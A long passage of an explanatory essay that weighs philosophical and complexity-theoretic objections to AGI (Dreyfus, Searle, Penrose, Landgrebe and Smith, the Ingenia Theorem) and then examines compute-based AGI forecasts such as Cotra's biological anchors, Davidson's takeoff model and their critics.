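The games and the simulated evolution avoid the shortage of text by generating their own experience, but they need a world for the agents to practise in. If that world is too simple, the agents master it and stop learning, and nobody knows how complex it has to be before something like general intelligence becomes useful. Twelve orders of magnitude more compute would let people try a great many worlds, but they would still need to recognize progress.

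Compute on that scale would also speed up the search for new ideas, even if the experiment starts with the ideas of 2020. Kwa thinks that with unlimited compute, people might get to superintelligence in days or weeks. He was simplifying a more elaborate model, which limits how far compute can replace researchers because its builders found it implausible that a fixed number of people could make unlimited progress just by having better computers.

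Since 2020, developers have added a little over three of the twelve orders of magnitude of compute. GPT-3 could write a passable essay, and its successors complete many freelance projects at least as well as professionals do. That much improvement with only about a quarter of the increase makes Kokotajlo's answer more believable than it was in 2021. But developers also trained the successors to solve problems with checkable answers and to reason at length before replying, which they had not done with GPT-3. They worked out how to do this along the way, with the help of the larger models that the extra compute made possible.

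## Objections that no amount of compute would answer

Some people think AGI faces an obstacle that faster computers can't remove, so they would expect Kokotajlo's trillionfold increase in compute to change nothing important. Hubert Dreyfus, Roger Penrose, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, and Iris van Rooij and her colleagues argue that people can do something that engineers won't get machines to do. John Searle grants that a computer might behave exactly like a person and denies only that it would understand anything. Whether a system is AGI depends on what it can do, so someone could accept Searle's argument and still expect AGI soon.

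### Dreyfus on skill and context

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that researchers could never make a program behave sensibly in everyday life by writing down facts and rules for it, as they were then trying to do. A rule to offer a coughing guest a glass of water, for example, needs exceptions for a guest who is choking and for one who is coughing to get somebody's attention. Each exception needs exceptions of its own, and a further rule has to settle which of them matters now. Dreyfus thought that people usually notice what is relevant without working through such a list, because they have bodies, want things and grew up among other people.

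His argument is that intelligent behaviour depends on skills and a sense of context that nobody can write down as rules, and that a computer can only follow rules somebody has written down. The first premise has held up well. Starting in 1984, the Cyc project had people enter millions of common-sense facts and rules by hand over several decades, but the system never came close to a person's grasp of ordinary situations.

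The claim about computers is the disputed one, and neural networks are the best reply to it. Nobody knows how to write rules for telling a leopard from a jaguar in a photograph, and nobody wrote any for the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012, which learned from examples. The computer still followed rules, but they were rules for multiplying and adding numbers, not for recognizing animals.

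Dreyfus took neural networks seriously, but he and his brother Stuart doubted that they would generalize as people do without something like a human body and human needs. The brothers told a probably apocryphal story about a network that the army trained to spot tanks among trees. It had actually learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones, because the pictures with tanks were taken in different weather from those without. Models still pick up patterns like this, but people can measure how often they go wrong, and Dreyfus's claims have done badly when tested. In 1965 he wrote that no program could play even amateur chess, and two years later one beat him. The growth of compute has weakened his objection more than any of the others here, since learning from examples became practical only with fast chips.

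### Searle on running a program and understanding

In the late 1970s, some programs could answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate it, a program would answer no, although the story doesn't include that detail. Some AI researchers held that such a program literally understood the story.

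Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagined himself, knowing no Chinese, locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English for matching Chinese symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in more symbols, which, unknown to him, are questions about a story. He follows the rules and passes symbols back, and eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's, though he still doesn't understand a word. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so Searle concludes that it doesn't understand the story either, and that running a program is never enough for understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* explains that he meant this to hold for any digital computer, now or in the future.

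Critics mostly dispute the inference that the room doesn't understand Chinese because the man doesn't. The systems reply is that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook and the scratch paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorize the rulebook and do every calculation in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

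But a part can do things that the rest of the system can't. A PC emulating a Super Nintendo can open a saved game that no other program on the PC can read. The man with the memorized rulebook might contain a second system that understands Chinese while he doesn't. Searle replied that the second system would know only which squiggle follows which, but that is the point in dispute, so he can't use it as a premise.

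Describing the program as a rulebook also makes it sound much simpler than it would have to be. If the program were a language model with 100 billion parameters and the man did one operation a second, he would need over 6,000 years to produce a single token. Few people have reliable intuitions about a procedure of that size. Searle could fairly answer that his argument was never about speed, and that working faster would not make the man understand any more.

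Searle's Chinese room argument has no bearing on whether AGI can be built, because he assumes that the answers from the room are as good as a person's. This is easy to miss because "strong AI" has been used in two senses. Searle used the term for the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind, whereas *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, a book review (Saba, 2022), treats it as an older name for AGI and lists Searle among the sceptics.

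### Penrose on mathematical insight

Penrose, a mathematical physicist, argued in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) that mathematicians can do something no computer can. He started from a theorem Kurt Gödel published in 1931 about formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules that a machine could use to produce proofs. For any formal system F rich enough for ordinary arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G that amounts to "F cannot prove this sentence". If F proved G, G would be false. So if F proves only truths, it can't prove G, and G is therefore true.

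Penrose's argument runs as follows:

1. If mathematical insight were computable, some formal system F would capture everything mathematicians can recognize as true.
2. Mathematicians could see that F proves only truths.
3. They could therefore see that G is true, although F can't prove it.

So F didn't capture their insight after all, and neither could any other formal system.

The second step is the problem, because a formal system that captured everything a mathematician's brain can do would be too complicated for anyone to check that it never errs. Mathematicians can show only that G is true if F never contradicts itself, and F can prove that too. Mathematicians also make mistakes about far simpler systems. Gottlob Frege, an exceptionally careful logician, spent years on a system for deriving arithmetic from logic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell pointed out a contradiction in it. Turing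 had already answered an argument of this kind in 1950. He agreed that any particular machine has limits, but noted that nobody had proved that the human intellect has none.

Penrose's argument requires the brain to do something non-computable, and no known physical process is an obvious candidate. He and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff proposed quantum effects in microtubules, tiny tubes inside cells. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that such quantum states would break down within about 10⁻¹³ seconds, whereas neurons take around a thousandth of a second to fire. Hameroff and his colleagues dispute the calculation.

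Even if Penrose is right, the limit may hardly matter for AGI. It concerns sentences that no accepted set of axioms settles, and very little cognitive work involves those. For example, if the Riemann hypothesis can be proved in a standard formal system, Penrose's argument doesn't rule out a machine finding the proof.

### Landgrebe and Smith on systems nobody can model

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Landgrebe and Smith argue that AGI is impossible because human intelligence is a capability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and nervous system, and nobody can model such systems mathematically in a way that lets them run inside a computer. In his review, Saba calls the book perhaps the strongest argument ever made against strong AI.

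Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, stress that their objection has nothing to do with hardware. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models, so without an adequate model no amount of computation will reproduce a system's behaviour. They define a complex system as one that keeps evolving, takes in energy, depends on its context and has no fixed set of possible states. A conversation is one of their examples, because each remark can change what the speakers want and what their words mean.

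The formal part of their case concerns ergodicity. In an ergodic process, what happens to one individual over a long time matches the average over many individuals at one time. Their example of a non-ergodic process is a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability, in every round. The average over all players rises by 5 percent a round, since (1.5 + 0.6) ÷ 2 = 1.05. But a player who wins half her rounds loses about 5 percent a round, because √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949. If everyone starts with $100, after a hundred rounds the typical player has 52 cents, while a few very lucky players bring the average to about $13,000.

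A machine-learning system has a similar problem if the world it works in doesn't resemble its training data. Low training error reliably predicts low error later only when both sets of data come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour and its surroundings never follow a fixed distribution, so no sample of past data is adequate for training.

Their own example, a gamble that two lines of arithmetic describe completely, shows that a non-ergodic process can still be easy to model. They say that this doesn't carry over to truly complex systems. That may be right, but their argument must then rest on the other properties of those systems, and it is much less clear whether these rule out a useful model. The computer scientist William Rapaport similarly objects in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023) that they have shown only that modelling the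 brain is impossible in practice with current mathematics, and haven't ruled out other kinds of theory.

The most doubtful premise is that AGI requires a model of the whole system. Landgrebe and Smith accept partial models and acknowledge that language models mostly get syntax right. AGI needs a model good enough to do what people do, and people are often wrong about conversations, markets and each other. Landgrebe and Smith also define intelligence as the ability to respond adequately to new situations without preparation. Human brains do this without a mathematical model of the world around them, so lacking one can't by itself stop a machine from doing the same.

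Landgrebe and Smith expect machines to do badly on tests whose material is absent from the training data. They have good reasons to distrust the usual tests. When OpenAI examined 138 problems from a standard programming benchmark that a strong model had failed to solve consistently, it found material flaws in 59.4 percent of them, and several companies' models could reproduce some of the solutions from memory. But Landgrebe and Smith published their prediction on 9 October 2026, six weeks before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which could not have been in anyone's training data. They could answer that mathematics has fixed rules and is therefore not complex in their sense. It is harder for them to dismiss the freelance projects that agents now complete to a professional standard.

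### A theorem against learning

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, offer a mathematical proof. They grant, for the sake of argument, that human thinking is a form of computation. They also give an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, better conditions than any real company has, including perfect data and free use of every method of machine learning, present or future. She tries to learn a program that behaves like people, and they define her task, which they call AI-by-Learning, with these terms:

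- s is a situation, described by a string of n binary digits.
- B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set that a person might show in situation s.
- D is the distribution from which she draws examples, each a situation paired with a human behaviour.
- K is the length of the longest program she can store.

She has to find a program A, no longer than K, for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

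The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the success rate of random choice. If 4 of 16 possible behaviours suit each situation, random choice succeeds 25 percent of the time, and Dr. Ingenia has to do only slightly better. The margin ε(n) may shrink as situations get longer, provided it shrinks no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d. She doesn't have to succeed every time she tries, as long as her chance of success also shrinks no faster than that.

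Van Rooij and colleagues call their result, that AI-by-Learning is intractable, the Ingenia Theorem. A problem is tractable if some method solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³. The proof uses a puzzle that supplies examples, each a string of digits labelled 0 or 1. The solver is promised that either some short, fast program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and must determine which is true. For the puzzle's NP-hardness, van Rooij and colleagues rely on *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (Hirahara, 2022). NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, and an NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in that class.

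Now suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. Anyone could run it on the examples in the puzzle and test the resulting program on fresh ones. If the program did clearly better than chance, a good program must exist, and if repeated attempts all failed, there almost certainly wasn't one. A fast learner would yield a fast solution to an NP-hard problem. Ruling that out requires assuming that no fast method, even one that uses random numbers and occasionally errs, can solve every problem in NP. Most experts believe this, but nobody has proved it. The assumption is slightly stronger than the better-known conjecture that P ≠ NP, which concerns methods that use no randomness.

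If the theorem applies to human behaviour, bigger models and more data won't help for long. If the computation needed doubles with every extra digit in the description of a situation, a millionfold increase in compute allows for only about 20 more digits. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that a system built within the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, however impressive it looks, and they call such systems "decoys". They add that building the mind piece by piece wouldn't help, because a fast way to build and join the pieces would also be a fast way to build the whole.

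### What the proof assumes about people

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap between the problem that van Rooij and colleagues describe and the one they prove hard. They describe learning from the distribution of human behaviour, but their proof requires a learner that succeeds on any distribution whose examples a computer can generate quickly. The proof therefore does not establish that human behaviour in particular is hard to learn.

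The mathematics is not specific to people. If "human behaviour" were replaced with "labels on ImageNet photographs", the same proof would show that no network can learn to classify the photographs, which networks have done since 2012. It would even rule out learning the trivial task of telling bright images from dark ones.

Human behaviour is also far from arbitrary. People who play chess mostly make legal moves, and people who write mostly produce grammatical sentences. Computer scientists know of functions that are quick to compute but almost impossible to learn from examples, such as the scrambling functions in cryptography, but nobody has shown that human behaviour contains such functions. It might contain them if people could run any algorithm in their heads. Guerzhoy doubts that they can, and points out that people usually write down the intermediate steps of a long calculation, and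 that including these steps in the training data would make the calculation easier to learn.

To repair the proof, someone would have to define human-like behaviour precisely enough to prove theorems about it. They would also have to account for inductive bias, a method's built-in tendency to learn some patterns more easily than others. Some method might be well suited to learning human behaviour, as convolution is to photographs, even if no method can learn everything well. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved human behaviour unlearnable, not that it is learnable.

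Language models also seem to easily exceed the theorem's threshold. Random choice among 32,000 tokens is right 0.003 percent of the time, whereas Chinchilla typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 14 percent. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that the theorem describes how difficulty grows with n and allows success while n is small. But then the theorem doesn't establish how large n must be before learning fails, and the situations people face at work might all be below that point.

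### Hard in the worst case

If the usual conjectures are true, no fast method solves every instance of an NP-hard problem, but the instances people care about may be easy. Training neural networks is an example. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) describes a theorem by Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest about a tiny network with two hidden units and one output. Deciding whether any choice of weights makes it classify a given set of examples correctly is NP-complete, and therefore NP-hard. Companies can still train networks with billions of weights because their data isn't the worst possible and they don't need perfect results.

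In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted a famous conjecture about worst cases, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a list of conditions with three variables each. The hypothesis held that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, gives the new method's running time as roughly

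2^(O(n log log n / √log n))

The exponent grows a little more slowly than n, which is enough to make the hypothesis false.

The Ingenia Theorem still holds because it does not depend on this hypothesis. It assumes only that no fast method solves every problem in NP, and the new method's running time still grows much faster than any fixed power of n. P versus NP remains open. Fortnow also notes that the method offers no improvement for many other problems in NP, such as finding a travelling salesman's shortest route, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

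The refutation does weaken the looser claim that NP-hard problems take exponential time to solve. People often assume this, and van Rooij and colleagues write that situations of realistic size would take astronomical amounts of computation. NP-hardness alone never guaranteed exponential growth, and the refutation removes one of the main reasons for expecting it. Nothing changes in practice, because the method tries every possibility unless a problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with almost 40,000 digits. Szeider (2026) calculated this threshold from OpenAI's own settings in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*.

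### The argument from the brain

People who expect AGI often answer all these objections by pointing to the brain, a physical object that is generally intelligent. The laws of physics therefore allow general intelligence. That conclusion is secure, and none of the objectors relies on the mind being non-physical. The brain also shows that general intelligence can run on ordinary materials and little power.

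Extending this argument to digital computers requires a further premise, that a computer can do whatever the brain does. People usually support it with a principle that the physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985, that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. Deutsch meant a quantum computer. An ordinary computer can also approximate quantum systems, but the computation required may grow exponentially with their size.

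Landgrebe and Smith reply that the principle is a conjecture and that, even if it is true, a simulation needs the right equations and a starting state. For a brain, that means the state of roughly 10²⁶ particles, which nobody can measure. This is a convincing objection to copying a brain exactly. By Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate, tracking every molecule would take 10²² times the power of today's largest data centres. But evolution produced brains without any model, and training produces networks that their designers can't fully describe. So it is possible to make something intelligent without first having the equations for it, though the brain doesn't show that this works in silicon.

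Dreyfus accepted that a computer could in principle simulate the brain's physics, but doubted that anyone could do it in practice. He also thought that a brain is intelligent only as part of a living body in a human world. A system trained on human writing learns about some of that world indirectly, and how much it misses depends on its task.

Penrose rejects Deutsch's principle. He agrees that the brain is physical but holds that its physics includes something no computer can calculate. If he is right, a machine could still have general intelligence, but it would have to use the same physics, so it wouldn't be an ordinary digital computer.

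Searle accepts the brain argument up to a point. He thinks that brains are machines that think, and that another machine could think if it had the same causal powers. But he argues that a simulation of a brain needn't have those powers, just as a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet. The comparison doesn't help a sceptic about AGI, because cognitive work produces things like answers, plans and proofs, and a proof from a simulated mathematician is as good as any other.

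For van Rooij and colleagues, the brain's existence doesn't affect the argument, because they assume from the start that a program for human behaviour exists. They quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are also possible in principle. They ask whether anyone can find the program, and knowing that it exists may not help, just as knowing that a password exists doesn't reveal what it is. Evolution did find a way to general intelligence, but it took hundreds of millions of years and didn't have to match any existing behaviour. Engineers who want AGI don't have to match human behaviour either. They need a system that does the work, and the Ingenia Theorem doesn't cover the task of building one.

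## Calculating a date from required and available compute

If AGI arrives as soon as someone has enough compute to train it, three numbers give the date. R is the compute that training would take with the methods of some starting year. C is the compute of the largest training run in that year, and g is the factor by which effective compute grows each year. Then

years until AGI = log(R/C) ÷ log(g)

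GPT-3 was trained in 2020 with 3 × 10²³ FLOP. If AGI would have needed a trillion times as much, the gap was twelve orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, it gains 0.556 orders of magnitude a year and closes the gap in about 22 years, around 2042. If it grows 10.7-fold a year, it gains 1.03 orders of magnitude a year and closes the gap in about 12 years, around 2032.

Errors in R have little effect on the date. If AGI needs a hundred times more compute than we assumed, it comes 3.6 years later at the slower growth rate and 1.9 years later at the faster one. R would have to be wrong by a factor of about 300,000 to move the date by ten years, as the change in g did.

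This simplified model treats R as a single known number and g as constant, and assumes researchers will have the right methods and data by the time they have the compute. More elaborate forecasts replace the first two assumptions with more realistic ones but mostly keep the third.

### Six guesses at the requirement

The best-known forecast of this kind is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) by Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy. It estimates when people could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would raise world economic growth from about 3 percent a year to something like 30 percent. Transformative AI isn't quite the same as AGI, because a system could do all cognitive work and still take years to change the economy, or change it while lacking some human abilities.

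She used six anchors for R instead of one value. Each anchor is a biological quantity that might indicate how much compute training requires, and she weighted each by how plausible she found it.

| Anchor | What it starts from | Median FLOP, 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network with feedback after about half a minute | 10³¹ | 20% |
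| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network with feedback after about nine hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network with feedback after about a year | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All the computation in animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10 percent is for the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low.

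The lifetime anchor is the simplest. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a billion seconds performs 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by a thousand because AI systems learn much less efficiently than children do. GPT-3's training data, for instance, contained about a hundred lifetimes' worth of text. She then lowered the probability of any requirement below 10²⁷ FLOP, reasoning that some company would already have spent the money if so little compute were enough. This raised the median to 10²⁸ FLOP.

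For the evolution anchor, she estimated that 10²¹ tiny worms called nematodes, at 10,000 FLOP/s each, perform 10²⁵ FLOP every second. Larger animals add little to this. Neurons have existed for roughly 10¹⁶ seconds, so the total over that time is 10⁴¹ FLOP.

The three "horizon" anchors carry 65 percent of the weight between them, and they come from a formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

- F is the FLOP a model uses for each second of experience, measured at a human pace. Cotra used about 10¹⁶, ten times her estimate for the brain, because she expected engineers' designs to be less efficient.
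- H is the effective horizon length, or how many seconds of experience it takes to find out whether the model did well.
- P is the number of parameters, about 3 × 10¹⁴.
- K and α describe how the number of training examples grows with P. Experiments suggested an α of about 0.8.

With a horizon of nine hours, or 32,000 seconds, the median of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP corresponds to about 10¹⁴ examples (10¹⁶ × 32,000 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 3 × 10³⁴).

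The effective horizon, H, was the largest source of uncertainty. A model that answers customers' calls can learn from each call, or even from each sentence. A model that has to become good at learning new professions might need to practice learning them, with each attempt lasting months. Most training would mix short and long horizons, and the average depends heavily on the mixture. In one of Cotra's calculations, a share q of the training goes to the skills with the quickest feedback, the same share of what is left goes to the next quickest, and so on. The effective horizon is 4.4 years if q is 0.2 and 15 minutes if q is 0.8.

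The genome anchor also assumes feedback over years, but for a network with only 750 million parameters. She doubted that anyone could quickly design such a compact brain-like system. She thought the anchor was more useful as a guess at how much of the training would need long horizons.

The weights are judgments. She thought it 80 percent likely that the long-horizon requirement or a lower one would be enough, but could understand someone else putting the probability at a third.

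### From the anchors to 2050

The other half of the forecast is the growth of available compute. Epoch AI's guide to the framework explains that it treats compute as a key bottleneck, so that a measurable quantity can stand in for progress towards transformative AI. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, lists the assumptions for the years after 2025:

- The price of compute halves every 2.5 years.
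- The most expensive training run costs $1 billion in 2025. Spending then doubles about every two years until it nears 1 percent of the largest national economy, which itself grows 3 percent a year.
- Better algorithms halve the compute required every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor.

We can apply these assumptions to the medium-horizon anchor. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft, took about 10²³ FLOP and cost around $1 million, so a dollar bought 10¹⁷ FLOP. At the assumed rate, a dollar buys four times as much in 2025, and a billion dollars buys 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the requirement halves every three years, it falls from 3 × 10³⁴ to just under 10³⁴ FLOP by then, which is still 7.4 orders of magnitude more than a billion dollars buys.

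Cheaper compute, higher spending and better algorithms together close 0.37 of these a year. Around 2042 spending reaches its cap, and from then on they close only 0.23 a year. Available compute meets the requirement in about 2047. (This leaves out limits that Cotra put on how much algorithms could improve in total.)

The full model combines all the anchors and their uncertainty. In *Biological Anchors*, the blogger Scott Alexander reports its results as a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100. Cotra's own median, which also took account of things outside the model, was 2050, and she moved it to 2040 in August 2022.

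The forecast was close for the largest run of 2025. The calculation gives 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the largest known run that year, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶.

### Davidson's feedback loop

Cotra's growth rates don't depend on what AI can do. But an AI system that does part of researchers' work should speed up research, and one that earns a lot of money should attract investment. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy adds both effects. In his simulation, spending, price-performance and algorithmic efficiency can all grow faster as AI takes over more tasks.

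*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* defines Davidson's target as AI that can readily do all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, which is closer to AGI than Cotra's target. Davidson's central estimate is that going from AI that can do 20 percent of tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that can do all of them takes a 10,000-fold increase in effective compute. At 2.5-fold growth a year, roughly the pace at the start of his simulation, that increase would take ten years, but with the feedback it takes about three.

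Faster growth near the end makes the date earlier by less than one might expect, because most of the gap must be closed before AI is much help. Alexander reports that the median moved from 2053 to 2043. Davidson still needed a figure for the total compute AGI requires. He used 10³⁶ FLOP with 2022 algorithms, so the uncertainty in Cotra's anchors also applies to his simulation.

### Why 2050 came to look too late

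By February 2026, when Alexander wrote *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, most of the forecasters he followed expected AGI between the late 2020s and the 2040s. He asked how a forecast with such good premises could be about twenty years out. (His account mentions five anchors and gives 10⁴⁵ FLOP for evolution, but Cotra's report has six and gives 10⁴¹.)

His answer relies on John Crox's 2025 comparison of the growth rates in these models with Epoch AI's measurements. Alexander reports that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and that it actually grew 10.7-fold. They were close on spending and the price of compute. Their largest error was in algorithmic progress, which they expected to grow about 30 percent a year but which was measured at 200 percent, meaning it tripled each year.

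Putting 3.6 into the formula gives 2042, not 2050. Cotra's inputs imply that growth in effective compute slows from about fivefold a year up to 2025 to about 2.4-fold a year afterwards. Crox's own write-up gives 2.5 for Davidson's model, which would put the crossing at 2050. Alexander also uses 3.6 for the observed growth of physical compute, which he multiplies by three to account for better algorithms and get the 10.7.

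His main conclusion still holds despite this. Cotra took her rate from Hernandez and Brown's study of image recognition, in which the compute required halved every 16 months. She then lengthened the halving time, because researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark but nobody can yet measure progress on transformative AI. She also warned that she had done "very little research" on the subject. In the medium-horizon calculation above, if the compute required halves every 16 months instead of every three years, the date moves from 2047 to about 2039. If it falls threefold each year, the date moves to 2032. So even the study's unadjusted rate would have given a date well after 2032, and she had hardly any other studies to use.

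The rate of algorithmic progress is still disputed, and the calculated date is sensitive to it. If physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year, a gap of twelve orders of magnitude would close in 16 years with algorithmic gains of 1.6-fold a year, or in eight years with gains of tenfold a year.

Alexander adds that Davidson's model gave 2030 when Crox put in Epoch AI's growth rates. But Crox had also cut the compute needed for AGI from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, because he judged that the AI systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5 percent of AI research tasks. The new growth rates alone moved the date from 2040 to late 2034, and the lower compute requirement alone moved it to 2032. The two together gave late 2028, and 2030 was his average over several scenarios. About half of the correction therefore came from a guess about what AI could do in 2024.

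A date of 2030 matches what many forecasters now expect, but this is weak evidence that the corrected model is right, because many of them have been looking at the same growth rates.

### Are the anchors doing any work?

The blogger nostalgebraist objected early on that Cotra's model depended mostly on one assumption, that Moore's law would continue. If compute keeps growing exponentially, people can eventually buy enough to meet almost any requirement, even simulating evolution. He added in passing that the estimate of algorithmic progress rested on a single paper about image classifiers.

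Alexander replies that every forecast has background assumptions and that working out what follows from continued growth is useful. That is fair, since "eventually" doesn't specify a date. But the objection describes the arithmetic well, because a forecast that covers many orders of magnitude depends more on its growth rates than on any one anchor. Alexander says that keeping only the medium-horizon anchor would barely change the result.

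A forecasting tournament in 2022 provides a direct test. The organizers asked about thirty superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, questions that correspond roughly to Cotra's growth rates. Hadshar put their answers into her model and left the anchors alone:

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Price of compute halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
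| Spending on the largest run doubles every | 2.5 years, on average | 8.4 years |
| Algorithms halve the requirement every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Cost of the largest run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Resulting median date | 2050 | about 2090 |

The superforecasters' inputs moved the model's date forty years later, to 2090, with the anchors unchanged. They expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, but also slower growth in spending, which had a larger effect. Their estimate for the largest training run was already too low by 2023. They also did not believe the model's result. When asked directly, they gave transformative AI a median probability of 3.75 percent by 2070, while the model gave about 35 percent with their inputs.

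Nostalgebraist was right about where the forecast was vulnerable, but the trend that threw it off was the one he mentioned in an aside, and the error ran in the opposite direction from the one a sceptic would expect. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety group Apollo Research, pointed out that Cotra had treated the growth rates as fixed numbers, which made her model overconfident. Had she given them distributions as wide as those for the anchors, the chance of an early date would have been higher.

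### Can a brain date a machine?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety, thinks the whole method is a mistake. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he argues that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that the amount a brain uses is almost no help in predicting when people will build AGI. He compares the method to forecasting AGI for the year when computers could draw 20 watts, because a brain runs on 20 watts. The amount of a resource that one design needs helps predict what another needs only if both turn it into intelligence at similar rates.

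Chess programs have reached the world champion's level with very different amounts of computation, which gives Yudkowsky's view some support. He also expected that if current methods were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would find new ones long before then.

Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, answers in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism targets assumptions the report doesn't make about how people will develop transformative AI. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he accepts most of the weaknesses critics have found but still considers the method useful for setting limits on the date.

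Upper and lower limits on required compute can be informative even if each anchor is a poor estimate. The anchors' medians run from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ FLOP, a range of thirteen orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, it crosses that range in less than 13 years, so someone who is sure only that the requirement lies within the range can still narrow the date to a fairly short window. But at 3.6-fold a year the crossing takes 23 years, and neither rate can continue without ever more spending. The upper limit also assumes that researchers would know how to use 10⁴¹ FLOP if they had it.

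A reply to Alexander on the forum LessWrong defends Yudkowsky's objection. If someone multiplies five guesses, each off by a factor of two in a random direction, the errors partly cancel and the result is typically off by less than a factor of five. This works only if every guess is roughly right. The reply argues that when an absurdly high guess and an absurdly low one cancel out, that is no reason to trust the result. It says the evolution anchor isn't a roughly right guess, because what nematodes compute has nothing to do with what engineers need, and that the other anchors come from the same sort of reasoning.

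According to *Open Thread 422*, David Schneider-Joseph found a similar weakness in Cotra's estimate of how far AI methods lag behind the brain. The estimate is based partly on comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves, which would have given much the same result twenty years earlier or later. These comparisons can't show how good algorithms were in 2020, yet the model counts all algorithmic progress from that year. If the estimate describes the methods of 2010, and methods have improved threefold a year since then, the compute requirement for 2020 is almost five orders of magnitude too high.

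The LessWrong reply also claims that Yudkowsky's new method has arrived. Reasoning models improved a great deal with little extra training compute. GPT-5 probably took no more than about ten times as much as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation took about a hundred times as much as the one before. Alexander sees this as a kink in the trend, not the sort of breakthrough Yudkowsky meant.

Under either description, a forecaster can count the improvement as algorithmic progress and fit it into the formula afterward. Effective compute is therefore convenient for recording unexpected improvements, but the 2020 version did not predict this one.

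AI has now passed the median of the lowest anchor, the lifetime anchor. If algorithms improved threefold a year, Grok 4's training run was equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 methods, ten times that median, yet the economy wasn't transformed. At 10.7-fold annual growth, the largest run reaches the short-horizon median in about 2027. Passing a median without such a transformation makes low requirements less likely, unless AI takes a long time to affect the economy. It doesn't refute the anchor, because each anchor has a wide distribution around its median.

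Alexander goes further and considers the short-horizon anchor ruled out, because models can already do tasks that take people seconds or hours. Cotra's horizon instead measures how much experience a model needs before it gets feedback in training. She suggested that skills learned over short horizons might carry over to longer tasks. If that is how current models came to do hours of work, the short-horizon anchor looks more plausible than it did in 2020.

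The evidence supports a moderate version of Yudkowsky's objection. Comparisons with the brain can't determine R to within a few orders of magnitude, and Cotra's attempt to narrow the range depends heavily on judgment. But the date she forecast was too late mainly because of one growth rate, and correcting it would have brought her forecast close to the dates most forecasters now give.

### Hardware dates and intelligence dates

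In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec estimated that a humanlike machine needed 10¹³ operations a second. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to provide them before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to do so by 2030. He gave a later date for intelligence, writing that robots as intelligent as people would be common within fifty years, or by 2038. In the dialogue that opens Yudkowsky's essay, an imagined Moravec announces in 1988 that strong AI will arrive in about 2010, but in the book 2010 is a date for hardware.

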